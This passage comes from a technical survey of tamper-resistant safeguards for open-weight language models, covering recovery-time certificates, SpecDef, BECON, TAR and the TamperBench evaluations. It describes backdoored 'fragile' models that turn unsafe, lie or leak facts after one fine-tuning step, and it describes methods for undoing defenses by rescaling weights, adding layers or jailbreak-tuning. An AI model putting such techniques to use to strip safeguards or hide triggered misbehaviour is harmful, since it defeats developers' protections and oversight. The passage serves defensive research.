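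In the worst case, simple addition is the best possible bound. Steinke gives an example in which a developer publishes several noisy statistics, and one person's record pushes all of them in the same direction. But all the random noise would have to line up for the result to be as revealing as the bound allows. If we accept a small probability that the guarantee fails, the total grows more slowly. For $k$ runs that each have the same $\varepsilon$, and a failure probability of $\delta'$, it is at most

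$$\frac{k\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')}.$$

For 100 runs with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each, adding the values of $\varepsilon$ gives a total of 10. Accepting a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails lowers the total to about 5.8. This reduces the limit on how many times more likely one record can make an outcome from about 22,000 to about 320.

If the second round is not private, there is no limit, since it could train the model to recite a record. So the guarantee depends on who else has the data. A hospital that trains a model on its own patient files can keep outsiders from using those files again. But VaultGemma's training data include web documents, and someone who fine-tunes it on web text may well use some of the same pages. The new model might then recite one of them, though only because the person training it already had a copy.

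### A secret key

The clearest case is a secret that had no influence on the weights at all. Suppose that after training a model, a developer picks a random 128-bit key $K$ for some other purpose, such as signing software updates. Someone who knows nothing about $K$ then modifies the model in any way, with unlimited compute and any data unrelated to the key, and reads a guess at the key from the result. The guess is independent of $K$, so the probability that it is right is

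$$\sum_k \Pr[\text{guess} = k] \cdot \Pr[K = k] = 2^{-128} \sum_k \Pr[\text{guess} = k] = 2^{-128}.$$

This is differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* explains that $\varepsilon = 0$ normally makes a computation useless, because the result cannot depend on the data at all. Here the model loses no usefulness, because it can learn from everything except the key.

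"Never outputs $K$", on the other hand, is a behavioral property, so the impossibility proof applies to it. For example, the adversary could build a model that outputs all $2^{128}$ possible keys one after another. This model eventually outputs $K$, which violates the property, but the adversary still doesn't know which output is $K$.

The guarantee holds whatever the adversary does to the weights, but it requires a strict limit on what the adversary knows. Even publishing a file encrypted with $K$ would break the guarantee, because the adversary could use the file to test each key.

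Most dangerous knowledge is also much less isolated than a random key. A model that has never seen the instructions for making a particular poison may still know most of the chemistry behind them.

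## What a guarantee against a limited adversary can rest on

Differential privacy and secret keys survive every modification, but neither lets the developer of an open-weight model predict how modified copies will behave. The most a developer can promise about behavior is that removing the safeguard will take at least a certain number of training steps or a certain amount of computing power. The impossibility proof does not rule out such a promise if the promise covers only adversaries who train the model in stated ways.

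### Recovery time and certificates

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues make the idea precise. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ specifies which weights the attacker trains, the training algorithm, the rule for choosing step sizes and any random sampling of data. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the loss on the attacker's data, which is small when the model does the unwanted thing well. The recovery time of a model released with weights $\theta_0$ is the first step at which the expected loss is at or below a threshold $\epsilon$:

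$$\tau(\theta_0; \mathcal{A}) = \min\{t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}.$$

If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite.

The one-weight model starts at 0 and has a target of 1. With step size 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so the loss after $t$ steps is $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 0.81^t$, which first drops below 0.05 after 11 steps. Getting below 0.05 takes two steps with step size 0.5 and one step with step size 1.

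Recovery time therefore depends on the attack as much as on the model. Since attackers choose how they train, a useful promise has to cover a whole family $\mathfrak{A}$ of attacks, and the family's recovery time is that of its fastest member:

$$\tau_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau(\theta; \mathcal{A}).$$

For the one-weight model, this number is 11 if the family contains only attacks with step size 0.1, and 2 if it also contains attacks with step size 0.5. Adding attacks to a family can lower the number but never raise it.

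A certificate is a lower bound on this number that the developer computes from the released model. The developer measures some statistic $\gamma(\theta)$, and a rule $B$ turns it into a number of steps such that

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \tau_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta)$$

for every model in the class that the certificate covers. A model that starts above the threshold always needs at least one step, so a bound of one gives no information.

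Experiments alone cannot produce a certificate. Each successful attack gives only an upper bound on the family's recovery time, because some untried attack might be faster. A certificate needs a lower bound, which requires a proof.

The family may also include changes that the attacker makes to the weights before training. The definition counts only training steps, so a guarantee stated in terms of computing power has to count the computation used for these changes separately.

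*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* gave an earlier version of the idea in 2024. Its "weak resistance" likewise sets a minimum number of training steps, and the paper adds three conditions:

- **Stability:** the model stays about as good at harmless tasks as it was before the defense.
- **Generalization:** the resistance also holds against harmful data that the developer did not have.
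- **Trainability:** other people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps.

Trainability is optional, but without it, people with no bad intentions would have a reason to undo the defense.

The formula for weak resistance includes the dataset and the number of steps, but not the step size or the training algorithm, so for the one-weight model the answer could be 11, 2 or 1. The paper partly makes up for this by recommending tests at learning rates ranging from too low for any learning to high enough to ruin the model.

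### The cost of doing without the released weights

An attacker can always ignore the released weights. No certificate can therefore exceed the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same capability:

$$\text{cost of removing the safeguard} \le \min(C_{\text{scratch}},\ C_{\text{distill}},\ C_{\text{other}}).$$

Here $C_{\text{scratch}}$ is the cost of training a new model from random weights, $C_{\text{distill}}$ is the cost of training a model to imitate the outputs of a capable one (distillation), and $C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost of starting from a different released model that lacks the safeguard. The inequality holds because an attacker who starts over overwrites all the weights, which is one of the possible attacks.

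No safeguard in one model's weights can change what it costs an attacker to train a new model from scratch or to distill one. Threat models such as that of Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore leave out attackers who can afford to do either. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves it to compute governance, meaning controls on access to large amounts of computing power, to deal with those who can train from scratch.

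The alternative that needs the least training is often another released model. In a small experiment, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news stories into four topics. They then scrubbed its ability to tell two of the topics apart, which reduced its accuracy on them to 53%, close to guessing. The scrubbed model took an average of 252 steps to relearn the task. The same network with random weights had not learned it after 1,000 steps, but the original BERT-Tiny, with neither the news training nor the scrubbing, needed only 75.

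So someone who wanted only this skill would have done better to download the original than to attack the scrubbed model. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the original started at only 34% accuracy on the other two topics, while the scrubbed model started at 96%. An attacker who wanted all four would have had more to teach the original.

A guarantee can also lose value over time. When somebody releases a comparable model without the safeguard, a certificate that the safeguard survives 10,000 fine-tuning steps remains true but may no longer matter, because an attacker can use the other model instead.

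### Same outputs, different response to training

Suppose an input $x$ passes through two linear layers, first $W_1$ and then $W_2$, with $h$ hidden units between them. For any invertible $h \times h$ matrix $A$,

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1).$$

As in the earlier example with two weights, a network with layers $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$ gives the same outputs as the original but can respond differently to training.

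For example, let the input be two numbers, and let

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network outputs 0 for every input, whatever the value of $c$. One gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error, with the training input $(1,0)$ and the target 1, changes the second layer from $(0,\ 0)$ to $(0.1,\ 0)$ and leaves the first layer the same.

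The output for the training input is now 0.1 for every $c$. The output for the input $(1,1)$ is $0.1(1+c)$, which is 0.1 if $c = 0$, 5 if $c = 49$ and −5 if $c = -51$. Whoever builds the network can pick any wrong answer in advance and choose $c$ to produce it. No test of the outputs can detect $c$ before the training step, though anyone who reads the weights can see it.

Transformers have a similar freedom. Their attention layers use the query and key matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by $\alpha$ and dividing the other by $\alpha$ leaves every output the same.

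Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show that training the rescaled network with plain gradient descent is equivalent to training the original with different step sizes. Updates to the part that we multiplied by $\alpha$ become $\alpha^2$ times smaller, and updates to the part that we divided by $\alpha$ become $\alpha^2$ times larger. With $\alpha = 10$, both change by a factor of 100.

### Misbehavior one training step away

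Bakman and colleagues use the matrix $A$ to show that tests of a model's outputs can establish little about how it will behave after fine-tuning. They call a model robust to a dataset $V$ if it still gives no forbidden answers after one gradient step of any size on $V$. This is a very weak requirement, since real fine-tuning takes many steps.

They prove in their first theorem that no amount of output testing before the step can certify even this. For a given step size and almost any $V$, they can pick a forbidden answer $y_0$ to an input $x_0$ and find a matrix $A$ such that the new network agrees with the old one on every input before the step but answers $x_0$ with $y_0$ afterwards.

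The proof first approximates the model with a simpler network and splits that network's last layer into two linear layers, $W_1$ and $W_2$. Suppose $V$ contains one example $x$, on which the output is too high by $e$. After a step of size $\eta$ on half the squared error, the output for $x_0$ is

$$f(x_0) - \eta e\,(x \cdot x_0)\,\lVert W_2A^{-1} \rVert^2 - \eta e\,(AW_1x)\cdot(AW_1x_0) + \eta^2e^2 f(x)\,(x \cdot x_0).$$

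Only the second and third terms depend on $A$, and together they can take whatever value is needed to make the output equal $y_0$. The proof requires that the model make some error on $V$, since otherwise the gradient is zero. It also requires that $x$ and $x_0$ not be at right angles, and that $W_1x$ and $W_1x_0$ not be multiples of each other.

The theorem is narrower than the phrase "any model" suggests. Its proof uses squared error and trains only the last two layers, although Bakman and colleagues say the construction extends to other losses. The proof also establishes the exact match between two versions of the simpler network, not between two copies of a particular transformer.

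A second theorem covers many forbidden answers at once. Each answer adds a linear equation that $A$ must satisfy, and there are $h+1$ unknowns. Bakman and colleagues' short summary of their work says that a single update can produce up to $h-1$ forbidden answers. With 4,096 hidden units, that is up to 4,095 answers, none of which the network gives before the update.

A certificate computed from outputs alone is therefore useless for these networks. The statistic $\gamma$ is the same for every choice of $A$, and for some choice the network fails after one step, so the bound cannot exceed one step.

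**Experiments with language models.** Bakman and colleagues trained "fragile" versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well as released but badly after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives scores before and after that step, in percent. Higher scores are better on the first four tests and worse on the last.

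| Test | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, AdvBench | 97.5 → 97.3 | 95.4 → 8.5 | 94.8 → 4.4 |
| Safe answers, Aegis 2.0 | 97.0 → 97.0 | 92.9 → 54.3 | 95.4 → 54.2 |
| Safe answers, HarmfulQA | 96.6 → 96.5 | 94.7 → 42.7 | 97.5 → 46.0 |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 58.8 → 58.2 | 54.9 → 6.2 | 61.4 → 12.6 |
| Recall of "forgotten" private facts | 0 → 0 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |

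The fall on TriviaQA comes from models trained to start lying after the update. The models trained to leak private facts kept their other knowledge. For example, the fragile Llama's score on questions about the world fell only from 93.3 to 92.7.

Examples other than the original 32 also triggered the hidden behavior. After a step on different Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama gave safe answers to 9.4% of AdvBench requests, and after a step on Dolly, another instruction dataset, to 22.3%. After a step on school mathematics problems, it still gave safe answers to 92.3%, so triggering the behavior required roughly the right kind of data.

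More training did not remove the problem either. After 200 steps on new Alpaca examples, only 31.7% of answers were safe. The model had learned to fail at a step size of $10^{-4}$, and it failed just as badly at every larger step size tested, up to $10^{-3}$. Attempts to build models that fail at $10^{-5}$ did not work.

To measure how much a model can hide, the researchers had Llama memorize random strings that it would produce only after an update. They varied the rank of the LoRA adapters. From rank 2 to rank 16, the number of strings a model could hide grew roughly in proportion to the rank, as the second theorem predicts.

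In all these experiments, someone had deliberately trained the fragility into the model. The ordinary Llama hardly changed after the same step, and Bakman and colleagues leave open whether anything similar arises by accident. The fragile models also differed from the ordinary ones, so a thorough enough test might have told them apart. The researchers reply that whoever builds such a model can add any known test to its training data.

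I find that reply convincing for public benchmarks and less so for tests that the builder has never seen.

The theorem matters most to people who receive a model from someone they don't trust, because they can't rule out a hidden weakness by testing its outputs.

### Removing information instead of hiding it

Fine-tuning might undo safeguards quickly because they only hide a capability and leave the underlying knowledge in the weights. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show that removing the knowledge does not guarantee slow recovery, at least when mutual information is the measure of what remains.

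Mutual information is the amount, usually in bits, by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. It can be measured between the released weights and a harmful dataset, and is zero if the dataset was drawn independently and left out of training. It can also be measured between the model's internal representation of an input and the right answer, and is zero if the representation is no help in predicting the answer.

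The reason is the ceiling set by the fastest-recovering version of a model. If function-preserving reparameterizations produce the versions $T_g(\theta)$ and leave the statistic $\gamma$ unchanged, then for any attack $\mathcal{A}$,

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \inf_g \tau(T_g(\theta); \mathcal{A}).$$

Both kinds of mutual information satisfy the condition, because an invertible change of the weights neither adds nor destroys information.

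This would still allow a useful certificate if every version were slow, but the earlier model $f_a(x) = ax$ is a counterexample. When released with $a = 0$, it contains no information about the right answer, $x$. We can also give it a second set of weights for a useful skill and train only those, on harmless data. The released weights still contain no information about the harmful dataset, yet one gradient step of size 1 teaches the model the forbidden skill and leaves the useful one intact. A certificate that relies only on mutual information and covers this model and attack therefore cannot guarantee that the attack needs more than one step, even when the information is zero.

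This happens because the input already contains everything the task needs, and the model needs only one adjustment to use it. Something similar can happen in a large model that has never seen a particular harmful document but has learned most of the relevant science from other sources.

Two models can even have zero information and identical outputs but very different recovery times. Take $f(x) = abx$ with the same target. If the model is released with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, it recovers in one gradient step of size 1, but if it is released with $a = b = 0$, its gradient is zero and it never recovers. Even an infinite recovery time under gradient descent gives little protection if the attacker can set $b$ to 1 by hand before training.

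Recovery time can also vary with the order of training, even when the information is complete. Suppose the one-weight model trains with step size 0.5 on one harmful example, whose label is 1 or −1, and ten harmless examples with label 0. In any order, the sign of the final weight reveals the harmful label, so the weight contains one full bit about it.

An attacker who trains on the harmful example again with step size 0.1 gets the loss below 0.05 in five steps if that example came last in the original training. If it came first, the harmless examples after it shrink its effect by a factor of about 1,000, and the attacker needs 11 steps. The second model looks safer, but it keeps exactly the same information as the first.

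**A larger step size removes some kinds of slowness.** In another experiment, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues added a small trainable part to Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, and froze the rest. They released 14 versions with identical outputs and zero information about the task. The versions differed only in the factor $s$ that scales the frozen signal fed to the trainable part.

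At a fixed learning rate, the version with $s = 1$ typically recovered in one step, and the version with $s = 0.02$ in 306. At $s = 0.015$, none of the five runs recovered within 500 steps. The apparent resistance comes entirely from the fixed learning rate, since multiplying the rate by $1/s^2$ (2,500 for $s = 0.02$) exactly reproduces the $s = 1$ run. A certificate could therefore guarantee hundreds of steps of resistance at the original learning rate, but almost none if it had to cover all learning rates.

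The attacker can change the weights instead of the learning rate. In the scrubbed BERT-Tiny, rescaling the query and key matrices by a factor of 32 cut recovery from 280 steps to 25 without changing any output. That comparison comes from a single run of a very small model, but the same kind of rescaling changed recovery speeds in 6.9-billion-weight models whose developers had filtered the training data.

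### Steep losses and tiny steps

If outputs and information cannot support a certificate, perhaps the weights can. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues try to slow training by making the loss curve more steeply. To see how this works, consider a loss with two weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(10^6 u^2 + v^2).$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $u$ by $1 - 10^6\eta$. If $\eta$ is greater than $2 \times 10^{-6}$, $u$ grows in magnitude with every step and training diverges. The steepness in $u$ therefore limits the step size, which slows progress in $v$. At a safe step size of $10^{-6}$, each step reduces $v$ by only a millionth, so halving $v$ takes about 693,000 steps.

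The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes this curvature. Its largest singular value $\sigma_1$, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, is $10^6$ in the example. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues connect the Hessian to the network's weight matrices. If a block of the Hessian is a product $PWQ$, where $W$ is one of the weight matrices, then

$$\sigma_1(\text{Hessian}) \ge \sigma_{r_1}(P)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_{r_2}(Q)\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2,$$

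where $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th largest singular value and the cosines measure how well the three matrices line up. So a developer can increase the curvature by increasing $\sigma_1(W)$, unless the other factors are close to zero.

SpecDef does this by multiplying some of the largest singular values by a chosen factor and adding layers to compensate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which an earlier method had removed hazardous biology knowledge. Without SpecDef, the model relearned it in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a factor of 10,000, training broke down at all five learning rates. Three optimizers that take curvature into account also failed once the factor was large enough. The model's scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most about one point, even with a factor of a billion.

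Even when nobody tries to undo SpecDef, it blocks harmless fine-tuning too, so it fails the trainability condition. A factor that is too small can also speed up training, because it makes the gradients larger without making the usual step sizes unstable.

The word "provably" also needs qualification. The bound on curvature is a theorem, and so is the limit on stable step sizes in simple cases like the example. But the standard convergence rates the paper uses only give a number of steps that is enough to reach a solution. Raising that number weakens the attacker's guarantee of reaching a solution but doesn't prove that fewer steps would fail.

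**What it costs to undo.** An attacker can undo SpecDef by splitting layers, and the paper bounds how many extra layers this takes. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with $n$ layers. For any whole number $k$, adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers is enough to compute the same function with no singular value above

$$M^{1/k}.$$

This is possible because the stretching in successive layers multiplies, so several moderate layers can do the work of one extreme layer. For a network with 32 layers and $M = 10^6$, the numbers are:

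| $k$ | Layers added, at most | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 64 | 100 |
| 6 | 160 | 10 |

The $k$ the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of $M$. If the developer raises $M$ from $10^6$ to $10^{12}$, the attacker must double $k$ to get back to the same values.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured the resources needed to undo SpecDef on SmolLM2-360M, a small model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of fine-tuning. When they applied SpecDef to every layer, undoing it required a model about four times as large at a factor of 100,000, six times at a million, and ten times at ten million. The highest memory use they report is 9.3 gigabytes, up from 1.6, and a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases could deter a casual user, but few people with a serious purpose.

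The theorem assumes a feedforward network and a defense that works through the largest singular values. A companion theorem shows that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, provided inputs are bounded and the activation functions do not amplify signals or change too sharply. The results extend to transformers under further technical conditions.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues go further and conclude that any method that works by slowing training is open to this attack. That conclusion depends on their case against the alternatives, which is plausible but not part of the theorem. They argue that bad starting points that training can't escape are rare and hard to find, and that a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks.

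A developer might also try to reach high curvature by ordinary training instead of rescaling. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tested this by rewarding high curvature while penalizing changes to the outputs. As the reward grew, the outputs drifted from the original, and no run matched rescaling's combination of high curvature and intact outputs. Limiting the reward to one layer, or to a random 10% or 50% of the weights, made no difference. This suggests that developers who want extreme curvature will have to rely on exact symmetries of the network, which attackers can also use.

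### Flat regions

High curvature does not guarantee slow training, even when the attacker leaves it in place. In the two-weight example, if the model starts at $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, one step with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ brings $u$ to 0 and solves the task. The curvature is the same as before, but only $u$, the weight in the steep direction, has to change.

An earlier proposal was to maximize the condition number, the ratio of the Hessian's largest singular value to its smallest. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large condition number is necessary for slow training but not sufficient, and that the gradients on the harmful data must also be small, so that the released model sits on a plateau.

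If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, one gradient descent step of size $\eta$ lowers it by at most $\eta\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2$. With a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.01, the loss falls by at most 0.00001 per step. Nguyen and colleagues combine the gradient's effect with the condition number to get lower bounds on the loss that remains after a given number of steps.

A certificate needs a lower bound on the remaining loss, but such bounds rest on strong assumptions. The loss must be bowl-shaped everywhere, with known limits on its curvature, which is not true of language models. The attacker must also use plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. The bounds also depend on the gradients at every point along the attacker's path, which the developer cannot determine from the released weights.

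The BECON method trains a model to have both small harmful gradients and a large condition number. In one test, users fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, with harmful examples making up 20% of the data. Without a defense, 23.9% of the model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful afterwards. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, shrinking the harmful gradients alone reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both reduced it to 3.7%. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from shrinking the gradients.

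The protection was much weaker against an attacker who held the weights and trained only on harmful data. The share of harmful answers rose from 1% after five passes through the data to 27% after 20 passes and 50% after 50 passes. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ increased the share from 1% to 48%. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

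### What a certificate would have to include

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that a certificate must limit how much progress an attacker can make at every point in every allowed attack. Conditions at release are not enough, because the model's response to training changes as it trains.

A simple bound shows what this involves. Suppose the developer can prove that every setting of the weights within a distance $R$ of the released ones is safe. Suppose also that, for any data the attacker may use, the gradient is never longer than $G$ within that region. Plain gradient descent with a step size of at most $\eta$ then moves the weights by at most $\eta G$ per step, so leaving the safe region takes at least

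$$\frac{R}{\eta G}$$

steps. This holds for any shape of loss. $R$ and $G$ depend on the weights and on the data the attacker may use, while the limit on $\eta$ and the restriction to plain gradient descent describe the family of attacks. None of these can come from testing outputs or measuring information alone.

With realistic numbers, the guarantee covers few fine-tuning steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues' noise-based guarantee on the average safety score fell to one half at a distance of about 0.004. If we use that distance as $R$ and assume a gradient length of at most 1 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, the bound is 400 steps. An attacker who raises the step size tenfold reduces it to 40.

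Changing the optimizer weakens the guarantee far more. Adam, which most people use to fine-tune language models, adjusts for the size of the gradient, so its first step moves almost every weight by about $\eta$, however small the gradient is. With 7 billion weights and $\eta = 10^{-5}$, that step is about 0.84 long, roughly 200 times $R$. The certificate for plain gradient descent would still be true, but it would not cover an attacker who uses Adam.

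## Experiments on safeguards added to a finished model

Proven bounds cover so few training steps that researchers learn about real safeguards mostly by attacking them. The two main kinds of safeguard that developers add to a trained model are refusal training and unlearning, which trains the model to lose knowledge such as the biology behind dangerous pathogens. A successful attack gives an upper limit on how much fine-tuning is needed to remove a safeguard, but a failed attack doesn't give a lower limit.

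The first widely known results are from 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a few harmful examples were enough to remove the refusals from models of that time. Their experiments included the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned earlier, and they found that harmless data had a similar but weaker effect. Those models are now obsolete, but the result led other researchers to look for safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

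### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues developed one of the best-known attempts, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which rehearses attacks during training:

1. Add an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this step pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text toward random vectors.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
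3. Measure how well the safeguard still works in the attacked copy, and compute the gradient of that measure.
4. Use the gradient to update the original model, together with a second gradient that preserves its ordinary abilities. Then return to step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights that minimize

$$\lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\mathcal{A}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

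where $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is large when the safeguard has failed, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is large when ordinary abilities have suffered, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. An exact gradient would have to trace the effect of each weight through all 64 steps. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as if it added a fixed list of numbers to the weights, so the gradient from the attacked copy can go straight to the original.

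The one-weight model roughly shows how much such training can help. With a released weight of 0 and a harmful target of 1, an attack with step size 0.1 needed 11 steps to bring the loss below 0.05. If training against this attack moves the released weight to −1, the same attack needs 18 steps, but an attack with step size 0.5 needs only three, one more than it needs from a weight of 0.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ made a large difference. An earlier method rewarded a high loss for the attacker. In models trained that way, the loss exploded in the first few steps of an attack, then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead rewards high entropy, meaning that the attacked copy spreads its predictions widely over the possible next words. In training, the entropy eventually stayed high through all 64 steps of the attack.

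Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions cover expert background knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and random guessing gets 25% right. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly. RMU, a standard unlearning method, lowered this to 31.2%, but accuracy after fine-tuning averaged 64.9% across 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With TAR, accuracy was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them.

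The strongest attacks matter more than that average, and four of the 26 brought the TAR model to 60% or more. The defense also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%. It did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded against TAR, compared with 72.5% against ordinary refusal training.

Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed, in the abstract of a 2024 version of their paper, that TAR resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and they gave a maximum of 5,000 in the text. They reduced the claim to hundreds of steps in the abstract published in 2025. They expected that later work could fix the remaining weak spots by training against more kinds of attack, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) continues that approach.

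### Small changes to the test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and an earlier defense called RepNoise, which is meant to turn a model's representations of harmful questions and answers into noise. They used the models that the defenses' developers had released, and only the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed the defenses could resist. Any one of several minor changes altered the result.

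The developers of RepNoise reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates they tested, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one.

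They also ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks left accuracy on the WMDP biology questions near 25% and that the third raised it to about 45%. In its best run, each attack raised accuracy above 60%. The published numbers were within the range of the new runs, so they were not misreported, but an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result.

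Replacing the developers' training code with a widely used Hugging Face program made the attacks more reliable. A model with RepNoise then resisted them no better than the undefended model did.

**Training settings.** One attack on TAR sometimes failed in the original setup but succeeded consistently with a slightly different learning rate schedule. Qi and colleagues noticed that gradients became enormous in the first few steps of attacks on TAR, and they suspect that much of its protection came from this instability. If so, TAR worked partly by making training break down, much as spectral slowing does, which would help explain why the schedule mattered.

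The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions without any fine-tuning, as intended. It scored over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the whole answer instead of only the first letter. A second version fixed this, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

The side effects extended beyond biology. The second TAR model solved 4.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama, and its success rate on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, 32.2% instead of 22.2% on one benchmark. Testing only general-knowledge questions would have missed most of these effects.

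Qi and colleagues also tested whether the defenses had removed knowledge or only hidden it. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless questions and answers largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions. A hundred such examples can't teach a model everything it needs to give those answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The knowledge that TAR had hidden also largely came back after training on text that TAR's developers had chosen as safe to keep.

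### TamperBench

If the order of the data can decide whether a defense passes, results from different papers are hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defenses added by other researchers, including TAR.

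They used nine attacks:

- fine-tuning on harmless data, either of all the weights or with LoRA
- fine-tuning on harmful data, again in both forms
- multilingual fine-tuning
- three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", known as backdoor, style-modulation and competing-objectives
- an embedding attack, which alters the model's internal representations while it runs and leaves the weights alone

For each of the 189 pairs of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 different settings, or 7,560 trials in total.

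An automated grader called StrongREJECT scored every answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Hossain and colleagues measured capability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Let $H$ be the average harmfulness score and $U$ the accuracy on MMLU-Pro. A model $m$ then gets the score

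$$\text{SR}_{\max}(m) = \max\,\{H(m') : U(m') \ge 0.9\,U(m)\},$$

where $m'$ runs over everything the attacks made from $m$. A model that starts at 45% on MMLU-Pro, for example, must still score at least 40.5% after an attack for that attack to count.

Without this limit, the search would favor attacks that make a model willing to help but bad at it. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model may give detailed, confident instructions that don't work, and the grader judges how convincing an answer is, not whether anyone could use it.

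Even with the limit, $\text{SR}_{\max}$ was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning did the most damage to 14 of the 21, with an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82, so an attacker gains little from a sophisticated method.

Not all of these scores measure the removal of a safeguard. Some of the 21 models are base models, which had no refusal training to remove, and Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any attack. The Llama chat models are better evidence, because Meta gave them substantial safety training. They ended up slightly more harmful than the corresponding base models because they gave better answers to harmful requests, not because they refused less often.

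TAR had the clearest effect among the five defended versions of Llama, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. Since the 10% limit applies to the defended model's own score, the attacker had little capability left to preserve. Another defense, CRL, reduced the harm caused by fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26 but made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

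Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to each of three models. On two of the models, four of the defenses (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) changed the average under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. CTRL and T-Vaccine nearly destroyed the Llama models' capabilities, yet the average was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

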